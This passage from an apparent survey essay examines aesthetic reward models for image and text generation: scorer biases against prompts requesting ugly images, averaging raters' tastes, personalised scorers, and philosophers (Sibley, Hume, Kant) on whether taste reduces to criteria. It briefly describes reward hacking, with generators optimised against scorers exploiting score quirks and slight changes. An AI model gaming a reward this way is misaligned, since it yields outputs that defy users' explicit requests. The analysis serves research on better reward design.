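Optimising for such a score can produce the opposite of what the user requested. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", a classifier rated faces from the generator PixArt-α 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation against HPSv2.1, the average rating was 0.87. Mannering and colleagues removed most of the bias by subtracting the part of each score that attractiveness predicts. On images from one generator, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores from 0.33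 to 0.09. However, the correction works only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

### Prompts that ask for ugliness

An artist may want a blurred, badly lit or unpleasant image. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested how scorers treat such requests. They had a model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for effects that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite, and each scorer then chose between the two images based on the rewritten prompt. A large model labelled which image fitted that prompt better, and its labels agreed well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

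| Scorer | Chose the image that fitted the prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP (matches images with text, no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (the same) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

ImageReward and HPSv2.1 are both built on BLIP- and CLIP-type models, so misinterpreted prompts are unlikely to explain the low scores. But the right answer was almost always the unconventional image, so a scorer that rated unconventional images higher regardless of the prompt would also have done well.

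HPSv3 had the same problem with faces. When the prompt described anger, it picked an angry face over a happy one 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. The researchers also gathered 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as motion blur or grain, and generated a clean image of the same content for each. Even when the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. It gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15.

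Generators trained on such scores fail to follow some of these requests. DanceFlux is a version of the FLUX generator trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, its image from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than its image from the ordinary caption.

One defence of scorers that favour attractive pictures is that most people want them. Guo and colleagues accept that the scorers do what their developers intended, but object that a default shouldn't override an explicit request. Prompts that ask for ugly images leave little doubt about what the user wants. Preference training also doesn't have to cause this problem. Flux Krea, whose developers trained it toward their own taste, followed the unusual prompts better than any other FLUX model in the test, although it also started from a less processed version of the generator.

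### Averages and individuals

Even a perfectly representative sample of raters would leave the problem of combining their opinions. Suppose that viewers fall into two equal groups and rate three images like this (the numbers are invented):

| Image | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy street photograph | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Pastel watercolour | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Glossy sunset | 7 | 7 | 7 |

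A scorer fitted to average ratings ranks the sunset first, although it is nobody's favourite. Pairwise votes have a different fault, because they show how many people prefer an image but not how strongly. If 60% prefer one style, that style gets the higher score, and a generator trained hard enough will produce it for everyone. HPSv3's data leaves out such divided pairs. Guo and colleagues point out that this discards the disagreement that would reveal unconventional tastes. They add that 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40, and that each had to match professional artists' choices on 16 of 20 test pairs before taking part.

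A scorer for each person would avoid averaging people's tastes, but the accuracy gained so far is small. The model in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) predicted which of two images a particular user would prefer 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which doesn't use information about the user. Its ranking of images correlated with the user's own at 0.45, compared with 0.40 for HPSv3.

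One obstacle is the amount of data needed from each person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) keeps the existing scorers and learns only how much weight to give each one for a given person. In a controlled test, the researchers fitted the weights to 100 comparisons and checked them on another 100. But they had generated the preferences from a weighted mixture of scores, so the method was bound to suit them. Real people may care about something that none of the scorers measures. For the test on real users, the team chose the 631 people with the most comparisons in Pick-a-Pic's training data and held back 50 comparisons from each. Pick-a-Pic's users made about 133 choices each on average, but most people who want a picture won't make 100 comparisons first.

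*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a way to judge images for an individual user from only a few of their past choices. One model writes down likely reasons for those choices. A second model uses the reasons to infer what the user cares about and judges new images accordingly, without separate training for each user. Because the standards are in plain language, the user could read them and correct a wrong guess. But a few choices can have many explanations. For example, someone who picked three dark photographs may like darkness, photographs in general, or the subjects of those photographs.

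## Whether aesthetic judgment can be reduced to criteria

Inferring someone's taste from a few choices and writing down the reasons assumes that words can capture those reasons. Philosophers have debated this since the eighteenth century. Some hold that a judgment such as "this vase is delicate" never follows from a description of the vase, however detailed. Others think that critics rely on general standards, or that the standard is whatever good judges agree on. The answer affects how far developers can trust a rubric for beauty and whose ratings a scorer should learn from.

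### Sibley's argument

In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) sorts remarks about art into two groups. Some, such as that a painting uses pale blues or has kneeling figures in the foreground, can be made by anyone with normal eyes and intelligence. Others, such as that it is serene or lacks balance, require taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a set of preferences. He calls words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish" aesthetic terms.

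His first premise is that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features. A picture may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, and we can always fairly ask which features give a work its aesthetic qualities, even when the answer is hard to find. His second premise is that no set of ordinary features guarantees that an aesthetic term applies. He defends it by comparing aesthetic terms with other kinds of concept.

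| Concept | What settles that it applies |
|---|---|
| Square | Four equal sides and four right angles, in every case |
| Intelligent | Enough items from an open-ended list, such as mastering facts or solving chess problems |
| Valid contract | Offer and acceptance, unless something like fraud or duress cancels them |
| Delicate | No list of ordinary features |

Being good at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and with enough evidence of this kind, nobody can reasonably deny that the person is intelligent. By contrast, knowing that a vase is pale pink, slightly curving and lightly mottled is not enough to show that it is delicate. It could instead be insipid, because delicate and insipid things have almost the same typical features. The same feature can even improve one work and harm another. Regular metre strengthens one poem but makes another monotonous, and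 a colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another.

Sibley concludes that somebody has to look at the vase and exercise taste. He thinks its quality depends on one exact combination of colours and shapes, so naming every possible shade wouldn't help. He denies that the problem is complexity or a shortage of words. His argument rests on examples and on how people talk, so it doesn't strictly prove that no list of criteria could ever work, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they have one.

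He does allow some exceptions. Thinner glass is often more delicate, and a grim enough description of a face may justify "ugly". Descriptions can also rule a term out. For example, a painting made only of a few pale blue and grey bars can't be garish. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later paper that defends his main claim, argues that his talk of such negative conditions has encouraged a misunderstanding. The conditions are still useful to developers. If faults can exclude a quality but their absence can't guarantee it, a fault detector should veto outputs rather than award extra points. Ban and colleagues found this when they trained an image generator.

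### What a trained function can do

Sibley's argument, if sound, tells against inferring beauty from a checklist of ordinary features. One part of the problem is easy to state in numbers. Let m be 1 if a poem has a regular metre and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if it is a marching song and 0 if it is a quiet meditation. A rubric with fixed weights gives

score = a × m + b × s

The marching song gains from a regular metre only if a is positive, and the meditation loses from it only if a is negative, so no value of a suits both. Adding a term for the combination solves this:

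score = a × m + b × s + c × m × s

If a is −1 and c is 2, a regular metre adds one point to the marching song's score and subtracts one from the meditation's. A neural network can learn many such interactions without anyone naming them. A rubric written for one prompt avoids this difficulty because its writer already knows whether the user asked for a marching song.

The argument therefore doesn't rule out a trained function that predicts aesthetic verdicts. His first premise even gives this idea some support. If delicacy depends on a picture's features, two pictures alike in every feature should be equally delicate, at least to the same viewer in the same setting. Some function then connects the features to the quality, even if nobody can state it as general conditions.

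Sibley imagines a man who resembles a trained scorer. The man lacks taste and wants to hide it, so he studies many objects and works out rules from what other people say about them. By induction and clever guessing, he often says the right thing. Sibley objects that the man is still guessing and does not understand what delicacy is. He adds that a slight change in an object could upset the man's calculations without warning.

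A developer may not care whether a scorer understands delicacy, as long as its scores are right. Slight changes are more worrying, because a policy in training will repeat any that happen to raise the score.

### Reasons that tell people where to look

The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg argued in 1949 that a critic's reasons direct perception, so they can be useful even if they can't prove anything. A critic who mentions a wavelike outline in a painting is helping the reader find something in that painting, which the reader then judges by looking. The critic isn't claiming that wavelike outlines make paintings good.

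Sibley cites Isenberg's claim that no purely descriptive fact about a work can assure people in advance that they will like it more. He doubts this as a claim about liking, but his own account of criticism is similar. Critics point to flecks of colour, name the quality they want people to notice, use metaphors, and ask how the picture would look with a lighter yellow. They also repeat themselves and gesture. They succeed if the other person comes to see the quality too.

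In 1790, Immanuel Kant denied that there could be an objective rule of taste, one that would establish by concepts alone that a thing is beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he held that a judgment of taste must be subjective, based on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and must also claim to hold for everyone. Someone who calls a rose beautiful expects others to agree but can't prove it to them.

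On these views, if a reviewer praises a painting for its dark central figure, developers misread the review when they write a rubric that awards points to other paintings for dark central figures. Such remarks might still help a model judge by directing it where to look before it gives a holistic judgment. This may not work, however, because people who follow a critic's directions look at the painting again, while a model's verdict may not follow from the reasons in its context.

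Sibley also observes that children learn aesthetic words from examples, with a parent or teacher pointing things out much as a critic does. If people acquire taste partly this way, it is at least reasonable to try training a model on good examples.

### General criteria for whole works

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley defended general criteria in his book *Aesthetics* (1958). He held that good reasons for praising a work ultimately concern its unity, its complexity or the intensity of its qualities. A critic may praise a novel for a subplot and a symphony for a returning theme, in both cases because the feature helps unify the work. Without some general standard, it is hard to explain why the critic's remark counts as a reason.

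Beardsley and Sibley disagree less than they seem to. Sibley treats moving from ordinary features to aesthetic qualities and reaching a verdict on a work's merit as separate steps, and his 1959 argument covers only the first. Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, again treats verdicts as distinct judgments. Beardsley's criteria belong to the step from qualities to merit, and "unified" is on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms. Sibley says in a note that he would also reject criteria for merit, but he doesn't argue for that there.

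A rubric could therefore list unity, complexity and intensity without conflicting with Sibley's main argument. But a grader has to see how unified a story is to give it 8 out of 10 for unity, so the grader needs taste for the individual marks rather than for the verdict. The evidence that model judges apply criteria reliably doesn't cover this case, because RuVerBench left out criteria that depend on subjective preference.

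*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* is more sceptical than Sibley. It argues that the aesthetic qualities of two works are incommensurable, however similar the works are, so even "this one is better" has no rational basis. If that is right, the single scale in a Bradley-Terry model doesn't measure merit, but it describes how people choose and could still predict their choices well. The trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study agreed with each other moderately often, so their judgements were stable enough to be partly predictable, whether or not anyone could justify them.

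Teachers face a practical version of the dispute when they grade essays. D. Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on assessment, argued in 2009 that criteria fixed in advance often fail to match a careful reader's judgment. A marker may find an essay brilliant even though it doesn't excel on most of the criteria, or mediocre even though it scores highly on each one. Criteria overlap, so the same strength can count twice. Sometimes the quality that matters most in an essay isn't among the criteria, and the marker notices this only after reading the essay.

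METR's reviewers had the same experience with code and wanted a catch-all entry on their checklist. Methods that add criteria after comparing a policy's current answers address part of Sadler's complaint, because new criteria can emerge from the work. But they still add up points, so the total can still differ from the grader's judgment of the work as a whole. A grader who overrides the total may be correcting the rubric or indulging a bias, and Sadler's examples alone aren't enough to tell which.

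### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume looks for a rule that could reconcile people's tastes, or at least a decision that confirms one and condemns another. He accepts that beauty exists in the mind and not in things. But he denies that all tastes are equal, and thinks it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal.

Hume notices that people agree more in their words than in their judgments. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but critics often disagree about which works are elegant. Two model judges whose rubrics both list "elegance" may likewise be measuring different things.

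His alternative is to rely on people who judge well. They need what he calls delicacy, the ability to perceive every ingredient in a mixture. He illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Judges also need practice with the kind of work in question, and they should examine an important work more than once. Hume also requires comparison with other works, freedom from prejudice and good sense.

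Scholars disagree about what Hume's standard of taste is. Friday (1998), in *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste*, finds hints in Hume's essay that it could be a rule, a decision, an ideal spectator or the test of time. Any reading that relies on judges supports training a scorer on judgments from selected people instead of from whoever happens to vote. The clearest evidence for this approach is that trained writers agreed with each other about prose much more often than general readers did.

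The cask story also suggests a way to select judges. Developers could make small, known changes to a text or image and see who notices them. This would test perception without requiring agreement about beauty. But it wouldn't be enough, because noticing a flaw doesn't settle how much it harms the work.

Hume recommends identifying people with delicacy by appealing to artistic models that have pleased people across nations and ages. The HPSv3 project did something similar on a smaller scale when it admitted only raters who matched professional artists on most of a set of test pairs. Such a test can remove careless raters, but it also favours people who share the taste of whoever set it. Hume's own judgments show the risk. He thought that equating Bunyan with Addison was as absurd as equating Ogilby with Milton, but few critics today would place Addison so far above Bunyan. His account therefore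 supports learning from qualified judges but does not settle who they are.

### Giving reasons before choosing

If some grounds for a preference are hard to put into words, asking people for their reasons could change the preference. In the best-known test of this, Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students rated strawberry jams. *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching guide to the experiment by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, describes the procedure. The students tasted five jams that *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Both groups then rated the jams from 1 to 9.

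Students who hadn't given reasons rated the jams in a way that correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average. For students who had given reasons, the correlation was only 0.11, too low to distinguish from zero. The usual explanation is that people who need a reason pick one that is easy to put into words, such as the jam's chunkiness, and then adjust their rating to match it.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises two doubts about the jam study. The students may have wanted to appear consistent with what they had written. They also wrote their reasons after tasting all the jams, so their memories of the flavours may have blurred. In an early version, five students gave reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings matched the experts' more closely, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

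The study is also awkward to cite against rubrics because the expert ranking it used as the standard was itself based on a shared list of criteria. Seven trained tasters had scored every jam on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma. The study suggests that untrained people do worse when they improvise reasons, but it doesn't show that criteria fail.

Wilson and Schooler's second experiment is closer to scoring with a rubric. In it, 243 students chose university courses, and other students' evaluations served as expert opinion. Some participants analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Rating every attribute also made people distinguish less between the courses, perhaps because each course had both good and bad points.

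Disagreeing with experts about jam harms nobody, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of which were captioned photographs of cats. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. All the students then rated the posters and chose one to take home. An average of 25 days later, a researcher telephoned to ask, among other things, whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it.

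| Result | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction, all students | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Later satisfaction, fewer art courses | 0.21 | −0.54 |
| Later satisfaction, more art courses | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The satisfaction scores are in standard units, with 0 as the average. Students who gave reasons found about twice as many things to like about the humorous posters as to dislike, although students who hadn't given reasons strongly preferred the art. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the appeal of a cat with a caption is easier to describe than that of a Monet. They think giving reasons changed students' preferences temporarily, and the old preferences returned after the students took their posters home.

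The details only partly support that account. It predicts regret mainly among people who took a humorous poster after giving reasons. They were the least satisfied, but the researchers reached only six of them. Students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than control students who took one (−0.10 against 0.23), which the account doesn't explain. The protective effect of art training is also uncertain, because the difference between the two levels of training wasn't statistically significant in the standard test.

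Both samples were small, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis report the related finding that deliberating makes people's preferences less consistent. Other research in this area has held up badly. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people choose better after being distracted than after thinking consciously. In one early study, 60% of distracted people chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who had thought about it. The MIT Press Reader describes a later experiment with almost 400 people that found no such advantage, with about 60% choosing the best option under either condition. That experiment didn't test the effect of giving reasons, but it is a warning against treating "don't think too much" as an established rule.

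The studies give developers of reward models some reason to collect a rater's verdict before asking for an explanation. If untrained raters explain first, a model trained on their choices may reward whatever is easiest to describe. LitBench's story judge was also less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before choosing, though it had learned that reasoning from a weak teacher model.

### Simple formulas and independent outcomes

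Research on prediction seems to favor explicit criteria over overall judgment. The American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that simple linear formulas often predict better than experts with access to the same kind of information. To predict how well applicants will do in graduate school, for example, a formula adds up their grades and test scores, each multiplied by a weight. Such formulas often did better than experts even when the weights were crude. Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining the information.

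Dawes could show that the formula was better only because he had an independent outcome, the students' later performance, which didn't depend on what the admissions committee thought of them. The same argument is harder to make for aesthetic rubrics, which also break a judgment into parts and add them up. If the only measure of a picture's beauty is a panel's average rating, nobody can show that a formula fitted to those ratings is better than the panel.

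A formula can still predict the panel's average score better than each member does. Suppose each rater's score is the panel's shared taste plus personal noise of equal variance. Each rater's scores then correlate with the shared taste at √0.5, or 0.71. A formula with no noise that captures 60% of the variation in shared taste correlates with it at √0.6, or 0.77. But the formula misses the other 40%, so a policy trained against it can neglect the qualities behind that variation without lowering its reward.

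PickScore's narrow lead over human experts may be a result of this kind. The outcome being predicted was the users' own choices, which show which image they picked but not whether it was good. The inputs also differ, since grades come from outside the formula, while someone with taste has to score unity or elegance.

The poster study suggests that, for some purposes, it is better to measure whether people still have the picture on the wall weeks later. Researchers could similarly ask readers later whether they remember a story or would read it again. They could then test whether a rubric's total or a holistic judgment made on the first day better predicts those answers. This would measure lasting satisfaction, which matters to users even if it isn't the same as beauty.

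### Taste without a top score

In *Why We Like Things*, an August 2026 essay in *Asterisk* magazine, the designer Celine Nguyen argues that technologists misunderstand taste. They treat it as an asset that some people have more of than others, and they value it because they hope AI can't replace it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called it "a new core skill". Nguyen replies that there is no optimal taste to acquire. If there were, people could train it by following an authority, for instance by reading only novels that had won a Nobel or Pulitzer prize. Li and colleagues at Meta used a very similar list when they fitted their fiction rubrics.

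Nguyen admits that her own education sounds like how a model is trained. She looked at thousands of images as a teenager, learned to sort them by style, and later got feedback from teachers and colleagues. She thinks people differ from models in being selective and in learning from things that seem irrelevant, such as the 1990s Belgian fashion she studied while designing software. Her evidence for this is thin, because it is only her own preference for Lydia Davis's stories over those of Claude Opus 4.8. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a single author's books made its prose much more appealing to trained writers, which supports her on selectivity but not on the limits of models.

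Her account of disagreement is more useful. She draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who took from Kant the idea that we can only try to persuade others to share our judgments of taste. To do this, we imagine how they would respond and try to win their agreement. On this view, people refine their taste by explaining it to each other, and their tastes don't need to end up the same. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's votes treats such differences as random variation around one shared scale.

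Nguyen also describes what can happen when one person's taste becomes the standard for many. The editor Gordon Lish cut Raymond Carver's stories, often by half, and helped make him famous. Lish also taught writing, and the critic Sven Birkerts complained that nearly all of Lish's students produced the same slight, fragmented prose. Lish's judgment may have been excellent for Carver but a poor target for everyone else. A scorer trained on one excellent editor's judgments would have the same weakness.

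### Styles that raters have never seen

Good taste also changes. Nguyen observes that once a preference becomes dominant, a backlash usually follows. Ratings record what people liked at the time, so a scorer trained on them has no examples of styles that appear later. It scores work in a new style by the features that work shares with older styles. If the new style uses features that raters used to dislike, such as blur or clashing colours, the scorer will probably give it a low score.

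The LAION predictor gave high scores to almost none of Picasso's pictures. His work was no longer new when people supplied the ratings, so this is evidence about the raters and the kinds of picture they saw, not about novelty. But it suggests that a similar scorer might have underrated his work when it first appeared. Scorers also sometimes overrate unfamiliar outputs, which is one cause of reward hacking, so a high score for a strange picture is weak evidence that the policy has discovered a good new style.

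Hume's account allows the rules of art to change, because he considers them only general observations about what has pleased people. If something that breaks a rule turns out to please, he says, it can't be a fault. A critic who encounters such a work can revise the rule, but a fixed scorer will keep applying the old one until someone retrains it on new ratings.

New ratings may not help if people give them too quickly. Hume writes that a first reading is hurried and confused, and that the parts of a work become clear only on later readings. Developers could show unusual work to the same judges several times, weeks apart, and use their later ratings.

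A policy also has to produce a new style before anyone can reward it. Suppose it writes in that style once in a million attempts, the style scores 1 point higher than everything else, and the constant k in the ideal-policy formula is 0.2. Training would then multiply the style's probability by about exp(1 / 0.2), or 148, so the style would still appear in only about one answer in 6,700. In practice, group-relative training might never increase its probability, because a group of 16 answers would almost never contain an example. Developers who want new styles therefore need to encourage unusual outputs as well as find judges who can appreciate them. Raters who qualified by agreeing with experts about familiar pictures may not be good judges of new styles.
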